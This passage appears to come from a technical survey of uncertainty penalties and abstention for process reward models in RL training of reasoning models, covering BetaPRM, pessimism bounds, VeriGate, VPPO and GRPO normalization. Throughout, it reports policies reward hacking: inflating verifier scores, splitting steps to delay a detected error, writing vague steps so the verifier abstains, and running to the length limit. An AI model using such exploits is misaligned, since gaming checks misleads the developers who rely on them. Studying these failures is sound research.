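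This quantity approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the minimum as $\beta$ shrinks. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance, which is the variance rule with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$.

Step A's scores are far from normally distributed, so the variance rule can be very inaccurate. At $\beta=0.05$, the full formula gives 0.28, but the variance rule gives −0.10, which is lower than any verifier's score. BayesianPRM's shift toward low scores solves the same optimization problem but leaves the adversary's penalty out of the final score, so with equal starting weights it would give step A almost exactly 0.20.

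### BetaPRM

Li and colleagues designed BetaPRM to give a lower confidence bound without an ensemble. After each step, the verifier outputs two numbers. The mean $\mu$ is its estimate of the chance of success, computed from the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No". The concentration $\kappa$, which comes from a small added layer, measures how tightly the plausible values cluster around $\mu$. Together they define a Beta distribution, a standard distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, with parameters $\mu\kappa$ and $(1-\mu)\kappa$.

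The training labels are the counts from Monte Carlo sampling. If $K$ of $N$ continuations reach the right answer, the Beta-Binomial probability of that count is

$$P(K)=\binom{N}{K}\frac{B\big(K+\mu\kappa,\;N-K+(1-\mu)\kappa\big)}{B\big(\mu\kappa,\;(1-\mu)\kappa\big)},$$

where $B$ is the Beta function. The loss is $-\log P(K)$. Suppose $N=16$ and the verifier predicts $\mu=0.5$. With a very large $\kappa$, it assigns a probability of 19.6% to exactly 8 successes and 2.8% to 12. With $\kappa=4$, it assigns 8.4% and 6.7%. High confidence therefore lowers the loss when the mean is accurate and raises it when the mean is off.

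Li and colleagues add a second term to the loss, $0.05\,|\mu-K/N|\,\kappa$, which lowers $\kappa$ where the mean $\mu$ differs from the observed success rate $K/N$. They block this term from changing $\mu$ so that it doesn't pull the mean toward a noisy label.

The verifier learns a low $\kappa$ when prefixes it represents similarly have very different success rates. A low $\kappa$ is useful information, but it isn't quite a measure of epistemic uncertainty. On an unfamiliar step, the added layer extrapolates $\kappa$ just as the rest of the network extrapolates $\mu$, and the loss doesn't force $\kappa$ to be low there.

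The standard deviation of the Beta distribution and the cautious score are

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}},\qquad r_{\text{LCB}}=\mu-\lambda\sigma.$$

If $\mu=0.80$, for example, $\sigma$ is 0.18 at $\kappa=4$ and 0.04 at $\kappa=99$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the cautious scores are 0.71 and 0.78.

Li and colleagues tested BetaPRM on problems with images, by choosing among 16 finished answers. The table shows average accuracy over four benchmarks.

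| Verifier built on | Standard verifier (%) | BetaPRM (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 36.45 | 37.74 | 1.29 |
| InternVL3-8B | 35.70 | 37.16 | 1.46 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 33.28 | 36.65 | 3.37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.15 | 37.81 | 2.66 |

The selector behind these gains scored each solution by its average $\mu$ minus $\lambda$ times the share of steps whose $\sigma$ exceeded a threshold, which is a different rule from $\mu-\lambda\sigma$. Li and colleagues picked $\lambda$ and the threshold from 15 combinations, while the standard verifier had no settings to tune. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of a better-trained mean.

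BetaPRM used $\mu-\lambda\sigma$, with $\lambda=0.5$, to find wrong steps in human-labeled solutions. Its overall F1 score, a measure of how accurately it classified the steps, ranged from 0.57 points below the standard verifier's to 1.16 points above. This test is closer to what a step reward has to do, and the cautious score made little difference.

An experiment by Li and colleagues gives better evidence that $\kappa$ contains information beyond the score. They used the cautious score to decide when to stop sampling answers and which partial solution to continue. On InternVL2.5-8B, average accuracy was 37.6% with BetaPRM's uncertainty, 35.5% with a standard verifier using $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ as its uncertainty, and 34.5% with a standard verifier using no uncertainty.

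In the comparison by Qiao and colleagues, BetaPRM gained only 0.69 points over a standard verifier and was less well calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.2858 against 0.2567. Most of the error was overestimation. The Beta distribution describes the spread around the mean, so when the mean is too high, a small $\sigma$ indicates high confidence in a wrong score.

Neither group trained a policy on BetaPRM's scores.

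### High scores escape the penalty

The formula for $\sigma$ contains $\mu(1-\mu)$, which is largest at $\mu=0.5$ and falls to zero at $\mu=1$. The next table uses $\lambda=0.5$ and $\kappa=4$, the value at which Li and colleagues start training. The last column gives the limit of $\sigma$ as $\kappa$ falls to zero, where the verifier's confidence is zero.

| Mean $\mu$ | Standard deviation $\sigma$ | Cautious score | Largest possible $\sigma$ |
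|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.224 | 0.39 | 0.500 |
| 0.80 | 0.179 | 0.71 | 0.400 |
| 0.95 | 0.097 | 0.90 | 0.218 |
| 0.99 | 0.044 | 0.97 | 0.099 |

With $\lambda=0.5$, a step with a mean of 0.99 loses at most 0.05, however low its concentration. An overrated step with a score very close to 1 therefore keeps nearly all of its reward.

Because the penalty shrinks as the mean rises, it strengthens the incentive to push scores toward 1. Raising the mean from 0.80 to 0.99 adds 0.19 to the unpenalized score but 0.26 to the penalized one. A policy that has found a phrase the verifier overrates therefore gains more from using it to push the score toward 1 than it would without the penalty.

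The same upper bound on variance applies to ensembles, because any set of numbers between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu$ has variance at most $\mu(1-\mu)$. If five verifiers have a mean score of 0.99, even the lowest score is at least 0.95. Using a low quantile also barely lowers a high score. With $\kappa=4$, the 10% quantile of the Beta distribution is about 0.20 when the mean is 0.50 but 0.988 when the mean is 0.99.

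The lower bound reduces the reward most for steps with an uncertain outcome, including sound steps on difficult problems. A step with a mean of 0.50 would need a concentration $\kappa$ of about 125 to match the $\sigma$ of a step with a mean of 0.99 and a concentration of 4. BetaPRM's second loss term makes such a high concentration harder to reach. Even when the predicted mean equals the true chance of success, sampling noise makes the success rate observed over 16 continuations differ from it by an average of 0.098 when the true chance is 0.50 and 0.017 when it is 0.99. The term therefore pushes $\kappa$ down almost six times as hard at 0.50 as at 0.99.

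An uncertainty estimate that does not depend on the score avoids the ceiling. Zhang, Ton and colleagues measure one candidate, the distance from the training data. Another is a penalty based on $\kappa$ alone, though no one seems to have tested that for step rewards.

### What pessimism guarantees

The theoretical case for lower confidence bounds comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset and can't collect more. Training against a frozen verifier is similar because the policy generates new steps, but the verifier gets no feedback on whether its scores for them are right.

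The core argument is short. Let $r(y)$ be the true reward of a response $y$, $\hat r(y)$ the estimate, and $U(y)$ a penalty that is at least as large as the error of the estimate for every response. Let $y^*$ be the best response, and let $\hat y$ be the response with the highest penalized reward $\hat r-U$. Then

$$r(\hat y)\;\ge\;\hat r(\hat y)-U(\hat y)\;\ge\;\hat r(y^*)-U(y^*)\;\ge\;r(y^*)-2U(y^*).$$

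The first and last inequalities hold because the error never exceeds $U$, and the middle one holds because $\hat y$ has the highest penalized reward. So the loss is at most $2U(y^*)$. If the uncertainty is 0.05 for the best solution and 0.90 for a padded one, the loss is at most 0.10. Without the penalty, the padded solution could score highest, with a loss of up to 0.95.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove a result of this kind for sequences of decisions. An action with little data can look good by chance and mislead the policy, a problem they call spurious correlation. A valid penalty removes this source of loss, and the remaining loss depends only on how well the data cover the optimal policy. For a class of linear problems, they show that no method can do much better. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021)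 gives a similar bound, equal to twice the sum of the penalties over the steps the optimal policy would take, with later steps weighted less.

Jin and colleagues subtract the usual exploration bonus instead of adding it. Trying an uncertain action is worthwhile when an algorithm can observe the true reward and correct its estimate, but training against a frozen verifier provides no such correction.

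The guarantee requires $U$ to be at least as large as the error on every step the policy might write. On step C, the ensemble's standard deviation is zero, so if the true chance of success is 0.10, no multiple of the standard deviation can cover the error of 0.85. The training data must also measure the intended reward. Jin and colleagues assume that their data come from the same environment in which the policy will act, but Monte Carlo labels may come from a different policy's continuations.

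Researchers can construct a valid penalty when the reward is a linear function of known features. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) uses the penalty $\alpha\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is a feature-based uncertainty and $\alpha$ accounts for label noise and the bias of the fitting method. The uncertainty $\sigma$ is closely related to the distance measure of Zhang, Ton and colleagues. If the confidence bound holds, the penalized reward never exceeds the true reward and is at most $2\alpha\sigma$ below it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) uses confidence intervals to choose among finished answers. The expected loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of human comparisons, so quadrupling $n$ halves the loss. This method also assumes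 a linear reward and known features, and it needs data that vary enough in every direction.

A process verifier learns its own features, so these proofs do not apply to it directly. They might nearly apply if the features were fixed and only a final linear layer were trained, but a policy under training can still find text that the features represent badly.

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, study a related method for rewards that score whole answers. The method limits how far the policy can move toward responses with high reward variance. They prove that it is no more likely than a method that ignores variance to produce a policy that performs worse than the starting one. The proof assumes that reward errors are independent and average to zero, and errors of this kind do the least lasting harm in training.

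When the reward variances in the simulation ranged from 3 to 100, the method cut the standard deviation of the policy's return from 0.13 to 0.04 with almost no change in the mean. When the variances ranged only from 70 to 100, it cut the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.12. A penalty helps little when it is nearly the same for every response. This also matters for GRPO, because subtracting the group mean cancels a uniform penalty.

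### Choosing λ

In the linear theory, the confidence level determines the size of the penalty. For a process verifier, developers have to choose $\lambda$ some other way, and a value that works for one uncertainty measure may be useless for another.

Hahami and colleagues propose a default of $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$ for the variance rule, where $\beta$ is also the weight of the KL penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. The idea is that a policy with more freedom to move needs a more cautious reward. But the resulting penalty can be extreme for step scores. A KL weight of 0.01, which Coste and colleagues used in some of their reinforcement learning runs, gives $\lambda=50$, and Step A would then lose 4.5 points from a score that can't exceed 1. Hahami and colleagues note that the $\beta$ in this formula need not equal the KL weight, but in practice that means $\lambda$ has to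 be tuned again.

A variance estimated from five ensemble members has a typical relative error of about 71%. A large $\lambda$ amplifies this error along with the real uncertainty, so two equally reliable steps can receive very different penalties.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, show how the choice affects selection among finished answers. They trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on typical responses, and used its prediction error to measure uncertainty. Then they put rewards and penalties on the same scale and varied the penalty's weight from 0 (reward model only) to 1 (penalty only). The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, when choosing from 512 answers.

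| Weight of the penalty | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 71.2 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 79.8 |

The best weight was 0.8, but ignoring the reward model was almost as good, so much of the gain came from choosing typical answers. On two other benchmarks, the penalty alone beat the combined score, by 11.9% to 10.1% on MATH-500 and by 22.1% to 11.0% on BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The right weight depends on how good the reward model is at the task. In policy training, however, rewarding typicality alone would only reinforce what the policy already tends to write.

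*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares values of $\lambda$ in PPO training with a whole-answer reward model. The model predicts a distribution of rewards for each answer, and an answer's uncertainty is the average overlap between its distribution and those of other answers. Uncertainty averaged 0.031 on familiar chat data and between 0.046 and 0.065 on unfamiliar subjects and languages. With $\lambda=10$, the value the paper adopts, an unfamiliar answer therefore loses on average 0.15 to 0.34 points more than a familiar one, while the best policies scored several points. With $\lambda=100$, it loses 1.5 to 3.4 points more, and the policy failed to explore or to learn a stable strategy. With $\lambda=0$, the model did only slightly better than a standard reward model.

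For step scores, a developer could choose the penalty weight $\lambda$ using a set of reliably labeled steps, including some that the verifier is known to overrate. $\lambda$ should be large enough to lower most overrated steps below the sound alternatives, but small enough to preserve the ranking of the sound steps. The set should include steps from a policy already trained against the verifier, because ordinary solutions contain few of the overrated steps that this training produces. If no value of $\lambda$ separates overrated steps from sound ones, the uncertainty estimate is not good enough to use as a penalty.

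### The cost to unusual steps

A correct step can have an uncertain score simply because it is unusual. Suppose a policy tries two approaches to a problem. The familiar one has a 60% chance of success, and all five verifiers score it 0.60. The unusual one has a 90% chance, but similar examples were rare in the verifiers' training data, so three score it 0.90 and two score it 0.50. Its mean is 0.74 and its standard deviation is 0.20, so with $\lambda=1$ its cautious score is 0.54, lower than the familiar approach's 0.60.

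If these two responses form a group, the leave-one-out advantage of the unusual approach is 0.14 when the reward is the mean score and about −0.06 when it is the lower confidence bound. The penalty therefore reverses the update, and the policy samples the better approach less often. Because the verifier is frozen, further training does not reduce its uncertainty about that approach.

The rule for combining step scores can make this worse. If nine steps of a ten-step solution score 0.95 and the unusual step scores 0.54, PURE's minimum rule gives every step up to and including the unusual one a return of 0.54. Under a plain sum, the same penalty lowers a total of more than 9 by only 0.20, but many slightly uncertain steps can lower it far more.

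Coste and colleagues warn that taking the minimum score across verifiers can reduce performance because it is so conservative. Hahami and colleagues add that this ignores all but the lowest score, which makes poor use of a small or highly correlated ensemble.

An outcome check can offset the disadvantage when the unusual approach succeeds and the familiar one fails, since a difference of 1 in the outcome reward outweighs a difference of 0.06 in the step scores. If both approaches reach the right answer, their outcome rewards are equal, and the update still moves the policy away from the unusual approach.

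## Abstaining on uncertain steps

A lower confidence bound reduces the reward for an unusual step even when the step is sound. Abstention is meant to avoid this by leaving doubtful scores out of the update. But the update still needs a reward for that step, and zero, the most obvious choice, can punish the step more than the lower bound would have.

### Four kinds of abstention

Suppose a policy writes five one-step responses to a problem. The verifier scores four of them 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.6. It scores the fifth 0.75, but this score looks unreliable. The table shows how the leave-one-out advantages of all five responses depend on how the developer handles the doubtful score.

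| Treatment of the fifth response | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the score | 0.21 | 0.09 | −0.16 | −0.29 | 0.15 |
| Set its reward to zero | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.03 | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| Set its advantage to zero | 0.21 | 0.09 | −0.16 | −0.29 | 0 |
| Drop the response | 0.27 | 0.13 | −0.13 | −0.27 | – |
| Use the outcome check (right answer) | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.40 |

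A reward of zero gives the fifth response an advantage of −0.60, so the update pushes the policy away from a step that nobody has shown to be wrong. It also lowers the baseline for the other responses, which moves the one that scored 0.5 from below average to slightly above. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) gives zero process reward when its verifier returns nothing. Its checks score from 0 to 1, so work the verifier could not check gets no more reward than work that failed.

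The effect of a zero reward also depends on how the rewards combine. Under PURE's minimum rule, a single zero gives every step up to that point a return of zero. Under Clip, rewards are never positive, so abstaining on a step gives it the highest possible reward.

Setting the advantage to zero removes the direct update to the step's tokens, but the doubtful score still enters the returns of any earlier steps. In the fraction problem, the inflated score of the faulty third step would add 0.70 to the returns of the first two. Leaving the score out of the sum amounts to counting it as zero, which puts those early steps at a disadvantage against responses with no missing scores. Replacing it with the group's average step score would be closer to neutral.

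Dropping a whole response because one step has an unreliable score also discards its reliable scores, and it removes long solutions more often than short ones. If each step independently has a 5% chance of an unreliable score, a developer who drops every affected response loses 14% of three-step solutions and 40% of ten-step solutions.

Falling back on the outcome check keeps the response and gives it a reward that is harder to exploit. But if the answer is wrong, the fifth response gets the same −0.60 as it would with a reward of zero. And if the whole group falls back on the check and every answer fails, the policy learns nothing from the problem.

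### Judging which scores to withhold

The simplest test for an unreliable score is a threshold on ensemble disagreement. *VERDICT* (2026) uses this test, without any training, to choose steps while a model solves problems that include images. Several verifiers score each candidate step, then adjust their scores based on the others'. A step passes only if the mean score is high enough and the remaining spread is small enough. If no candidate passes, the method takes the one with the highest mean minus spread, which is a lower confidence bound.

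Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, propose a measure that needs only one generative verifier, which they call CoT Entropy. The verifier writes ten rationales for each step, and each rationale ends in a verdict on whether the step contains an error. Averaging the probability of the verdict "error" over the rationales gives $\bar p$, and the uncertainty is the entropy

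$$H=-\bar p\log\bar p-(1-\bar p)\log(1-\bar p).$$

It is zero when every rationale leads to the same verdict with certainty, 0.33 when $\bar p=0.1$, and 0.69, its maximum, when $\bar p=0.5$.

They tested the measure on 1,152 human-labeled steps from solutions to MATH problems, with Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct as the verifier. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a wrong verdict has higher uncertainty than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column is the average F1 score for finding errors as the verifier skips between none and 70% of the steps, most uncertain first. (It is the published area under the F1 curve divided by 0.7, the width of that range.)

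| Uncertainty measure | AUROC | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Entropy of the text, without grouping by verdict | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Verifier's own estimate that it is right | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Similarity of rationales (MiniLM embeddings) | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Similarity of rationales (NV-Embed embeddings) | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| CoT Entropy | 0.68 | 0.50 |

CoT Entropy did best on both metrics, but an AUROC of 0.68 means that many wrong verdicts still look more certain than right ones. Its AUROC lead over the MiniLM similarity measure is smaller than that measure's variation between runs.

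The verifier was weak. It judged 77.4% of steps correctly, but calling every step sound would have been right 88.9% of the time, since only 129 steps contained errors. Its accuracy and F1 score of 0.40 imply that it caught about 87 of those errors, missed about 42, and wrongly flagged about 218 sound steps. Because most of its mistakes were false alarms, abstaining on uncertain verdicts would mainly keep sound steps from being penalized. It is less clear how well the uncertainty measure detects missed errors, which cause flawed steps to be rewarded.

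Ye and colleagues also split the entropy into two parts. If half the rationales lead to a confident "error" and the other half to a confident "no error", the uncertainty comes from variation between rationales, which they treat as epistemic. If every rationale leaves the verifier evenly split between the two verdicts, they attribute the uncertainty to noise in the labels. The epistemic part alone was almost as good as the total at identifying wrong verdicts. But as with repeated critiques, a mistake the verifier makes every time produces no variation, so the epistemic part doesn't detect it.

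The paper leaves reinforcement learning to future work. Reinforcement learning with this method would take a lot of compute, because eight responses of ten steps each would need 800 rationales from a 72-billion-parameter model, or ten per step.

### VeriGate

VeriGate avoids estimating uncertainty altogether. For each problem, Agrawal and colleagues sample eight responses and run the outcome check. If some pass and some fail, training uses ordinary GRPO and ignores the process verifier. If all pass, there is no update. Only if all fail do step scores determine the advantages, through normalized sums of the scores from each step onward. (This normalization also cancels any inflation that raises or stretches all the returns in a group equally.)

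Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on MATH for 900 updates, with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the process verifier. The table shows percent accuracy, and the average is over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Average | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check, GRPO | 24.8 | 15.1 | 39.8 |
| Outcome check, Dr. GRPO | 26.6 | 15.7 | 44.4 |
| Product of step scores | 10.0 | 3.6 | 14.2 |
| Product of step scores, with gate | 26.7 | 25.3 | 39.6 |
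| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7 | 7.2 | 34.0 |
| VeriGate without summing later scores | 25.3 | 21.7 | 38.4 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 | 27.7 | 41.6 |

The gate improves accuracy more than any other part of the method. Adding it to the product of step scores raised average accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7%, close to the full method's accuracy. Summing later scores added 2.5 points.

The improvement over the outcome check is less certain. VeriGate's published gains of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one are averages of relative improvements. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively. About two of the three points for the smaller model come from AMC. Dr. GRPO, which uses no process verifier, has a higher average accuracy than VeriGate on the other five benchmarks.

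To look for reward hacking, Agrawal and colleagues plotted the process reward and the outcome reward during training. When the policy trained on the product of step scores, the process reward rose quickly while the outcome reward stayed nearly flat. With VeriGate, the process reward rose more slowly, and fewer wrong answers received high scores. But the curves come from problems that the policy still could not solve after an epoch of GRPO, and the outcome reward stayed near zero for every method. The curves therefore show less score inflation with VeriGate, but hardly any improvement in answers to justify the remaining rise in scores.

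Scoring the policies with a second process verifier gave similar results. The policy trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 under the Qwen verifier used in training but only 0.03 under Math-Shepherd. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 under Qwen and 0.14 under Math-Shepherd. The smaller gap suggests that it exploited the training verifier less, yet the two policies answered about equally few problems correctly (1.6% for VeriGate and 1.7% for the other).

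Because the gate depends on the outcome check, it opens on the hardest problems whether or not the verifier is reliable there. Evidence in *VeriGate* suggests that the verifier is less reliable on harder problems. The product of step scores separated right from wrong solutions reasonably well on MATH-500, but much less well on two harder sets, OlympiadBench and especially DAPO-MATH. Many right solutions in those two sets scored low. Before training, the smaller model failed every attempt on 82.9% of DAPO-MATH problems, so the process verifier would initially determine most of the updates there.

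Step scores can still be useful on such problems. In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues trained only on 2,969 MATH problems that the policy had failed to solve after an epoch of GRPO. Average accuracy on the six benchmarks was 24.7% with VeriGate, 23.4% with the product of step scores and 14.9% with the outcome check. They also tried adding the outcome reward to every step score on every problem, but no weight gave consistent improvements.

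The gate also closes on a problem as soon as one of the eight responses succeeds, which limits its effect. On problems where no response ever succeeds, a policy can keep learning whatever the verifier overrates.

Another option is to train less on problems the policy has little chance of solving. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, predicted the policy's success on candidate problems and trained mostly on those closest to a 50% chance. With the same number of generated tokens, this raised accuracy on held-out MATH problems over ordinary GRPO by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The method required no process verifier. Doubling ordinary GRPO's initial learning rate came within half a point of the method's accuracy.

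### Rewarding the steps before the first error

VeriGate uses every step score once the gate is open. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) takes only the position of the first detected error from the process verifier. Its method, VPPO, gives every token of a correct answer a value of 1. In a wrong answer, the steps before the first detected error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. The advantage is this value minus the group's average, without division by the standard deviation.

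The argument for this is that wrong solutions often begin well. In 3,000 wrong responses from training, 88% had at least one sound step before the first detected error, and on average these steps made up 34% of the solution. Sampling 32 new continuations from the sound beginning of each wrong response to 30 AIME problems solved eight problems that the policy had failed in all 32 of its original attempts. Part of that success may come from more tries, since 32 beginnings with 32 continuations each make 1,024 attempts per problem.

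VPPO treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the first error. On 1,700 labeled solutions with wrong answers, this rule found the actual first error 63.2% of the time. It chose an earlier step in 25.0% of solutions, which only withholds reward from sound steps. It chose a later step in 7.3%, which rewards a faulty step, and found no error in 4.5%. A threshold of 0.5 would have doubled the late choices to 14.6%.

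If the verifier finds no error in a wrong answer, every token gets a reward of 0. This is a form of abstention, but here it amounts to falling back on the outcome check, which the response has already failed.

Even the 0.5 reward for a sound beginning can become a penalty. Suppose there are eight responses, and the rewarded beginning makes up 34% of each wrong one.

| Right answers in the group | Group average | Advantage before the error | Advantage from the error onward |
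|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.59 | −0.09 | −0.59 |
| 6 | 0.79 | −0.29 | −0.79 |

When half the answers are right, the update gives sound steps negative advantages, which push the policy away from them. Liu and colleagues tried replacing these advantages with zero. This raised average accuracy from 44.0% to 44.8% on Qwen3-4B, an instruction-tuned model, but lowered it by 0.7 and 0.8 points on two base models, so protecting sound steps evidently does not always make up for the lost training signal.

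The best version for each model gave these average accuracies on eight mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| Policy | GRPO | GRPO without division by the standard deviation | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 43.3 | 44.8 |

The middle column is the fairer comparison, and the gain there is 1.0 to 1.5 points. Mixing the average step score into the outcome reward did worse than GRPO on all three models.

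The first version of the rule rewarded everything before the first error. The policy exploited this by splitting a long step that contained an error into many short ones, so that more text came before the mistake. The corrected rule withholds reward from the text just before the error, over a length equal to that of the problem statement. This greatly reduced the number of steps. In one example, a policy trained with the first version used 26 steps on a problem that a policy trained with the corrected rule solved in four. The correction also raised accuracy on Qwen3-4B-Base from 34.4% to 35.4%.

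### Centering the scores of wrong answers

In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) give each answer a bonus based on its process score. Right answers receive their full score, while wrong answers receive their score minus the average for wrong answers in their group. In one example, a fluent solution to an optimization problem wrongly assumes that all the variables are equal. Its process score is 0.736, and the wrong answers in its group average 0.643, so its bonus is only 0.093. They multiply the bonus by a fixed weight and add it to the outcome advantage.

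The process scores come from the median prediction of Park and colleagues' calibrated verifier. The method also lowers the score of any three-step window in which the step scores vary widely. A clear error after two sound steps also produces this variation, so it does not measure the verifier's uncertainty.

The policy, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reached 74.9% on MATH-500 with eight responses per problem, compared with 69.7% for an outcome-only method with sixteen. Without the centering, accuracy fell to 67.8%.

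Rezaei Ravari and colleagues subtract a baseline only from wrong answers, which pushes the policy toward right ones, much as a larger weight on the outcome check would. Their claim that this centering reduces noise without changing the expected gradient would be true if they subtracted the same baseline from every response. When they subtracted one average from all responses, accuracy was 63.8%, compared with 74.1% for their method with the same four responses per problem. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra weight on right answers, and no experiment separates this effect from noise reduction.

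Another experiment tested a form of abstention by dropping responses whose step scores varied too much. With four responses per problem, this reached 63.0% on MATH-500, compared with 68.4% for the outcome-only method with eight. Dropping responses therefore probably did more harm than good, although the difference in sample size makes the comparison uneven.

### The incentive to write unclear steps

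Neutral abstention may encourage the policy to write steps that the verifier can't judge. Suppose the judged steps in a group average 0.6, and an attempt is going so badly that its next step would score 0.3 on average if written clearly. The expected advantage of a clear step is then −0.3. If the policy writes the step so vaguely that the verifier abstains, the advantage is zero. Vagueness therefore gives a higher expected advantage whenever an attempt is going worse than average, which is also when scrutiny is most useful.

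A reward of zero removes this incentive, because a vague step then gets −0.6. But it also penalizes sound steps that are unusual. The incentive is strongest when undetected errors count as sound, because a wrong step that the verifier cannot judge then earns full credit.

No one seems to have tested this with abstention based on a process verifier's uncertainty. The closest evidence comes from responses that reach the length limit before giving an answer. The outcome check has no answer to evaluate, so developers must either count these responses as failures or leave them out of the update.

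*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares these options on a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. When unfinished responses counted as failures, they became less common. When the researchers dropped them from both the update and the group average, they became steadily more common and overall training accuracy declined, even though the finished responses became more accurate. The report describes this as a form of reward hacking. Setting their advantage to zero but still counting them as failures in the group average gave results in between. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, where few responses are cut off, all three policies were equally accurate, so punishing unfinished responses had done no lasting harm.

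Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, found a similar pattern in training on programming problems. When they set the advantage to zero for a larger share of unfinished responses, responses grew faster and ended up closer to the length limit. When they did this for all unfinished responses, accuracy peaked early and then fell rapidly. Final accuracy was highest when they did it for only a random share of the unfinished responses that were not repetitive.

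Other results are mixed. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, found that leaving out unfinished responses helped substantially with an 8,000-token limit, where many of them contained sound reasoning. With a 20,000-token limit, it mostly removed unproductive responses, and the policy's responses tended to get longer. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), punishing unfinished responses worked better than leaving them out in the last stage of training, which had a 32,000-token limit.

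These experiments support the objection, but length is an unusually easy way to avoid being scored, because a policy only has to keep writing. Longer reasoning can also be useful in itself. Writing a step that confuses a process verifier may be harder to learn than writing one that is safely correct. When Xie and colleagues raised the penalty for flagged steps fivefold, their policy turned to long, simple, correct steps instead of obscure ones.

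A developer could reduce the incentive to be vague by giving unjudged steps a reward somewhat below the group average. In the example, a reward of 0.4 would make vagueness worthwhile only for steps expected to score below 0.4, instead of below 0.6. A sound but unusual step would lose 0.2 instead of 0.6. The developer could also track how often the verifier abstains, as the Skywork researchers tracked unfinished responses. If the abstention rate rises during training but accuracy doesn't, the policy may be learning to write steps that the verifier abstains on.

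## What group normalization does to a penalty

A penalty lowers a reward, but the policy learns only from the advantage. GRPO computes the advantage by subtracting the mean reward of a group of responses and dividing by the standard deviation. These two operations can cancel a penalty or magnify it, so penalizing uncertain scores does not necessarily make the policy update more conservative.

### Why shifts and scales cancel

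Suppose every reward in a group changes from $r_i$ to $ar_i+b$, with $a>0$. The mean $\bar r$ becomes $a\bar r+b$ and the standard deviation $s$ becomes $as$, so the new advantage is

$$A_i'=\frac{(ar_i+b)-(a\bar r+b)}{as}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}=A_i.$$

If every response loses 0.20 for uncertainty, then $b=-0.20$ and the update is the same as with no penalty. The update also stays the same if a developer distrusts a verifier and multiplies all its scores by 0.1. The table shows the advantage of the last of four responses under GRPO and under the leave-one-out baseline, which does not divide by the standard deviation.

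| Rewards | GRPO | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 | 1.73 | 0.02 |
| The same, minus 0.20 | 1.73 | 0.02 |
| The same, times 0.1 | 1.73 | 0.002 |

In the second row, the mean is 0.505 and the standard deviation is about 0.0087, so the last response is 0.015/0.0087 ≈ 1.73 standard deviations above the mean. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule that when the other $n-1$ rewards in a group are equal, a single higher reward gets an advantage of $\sqrt{n-1}$, regardless of the size of the gap. The advantage is 2.65 in a group of eight and 3.87 in a group of sixteen.

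The gap of 0.02 could come entirely from the penalty. Suppose five verifiers give each of four responses a mean score of 0.56, with standard deviations of 0.06, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.04. Subtracting one standard deviation produces the rewards in the second row. The last response then gets a full-sized positive update because its five scores were slightly closer together. A standard deviation estimated from five scores is typically off by about a third, so this difference may be chance. Reducing $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.01 shrinks the gap to 0.0002 but leaves the advantage at 1.73. (Most implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which matters only when the spread of rewards is about as small as the constant.)

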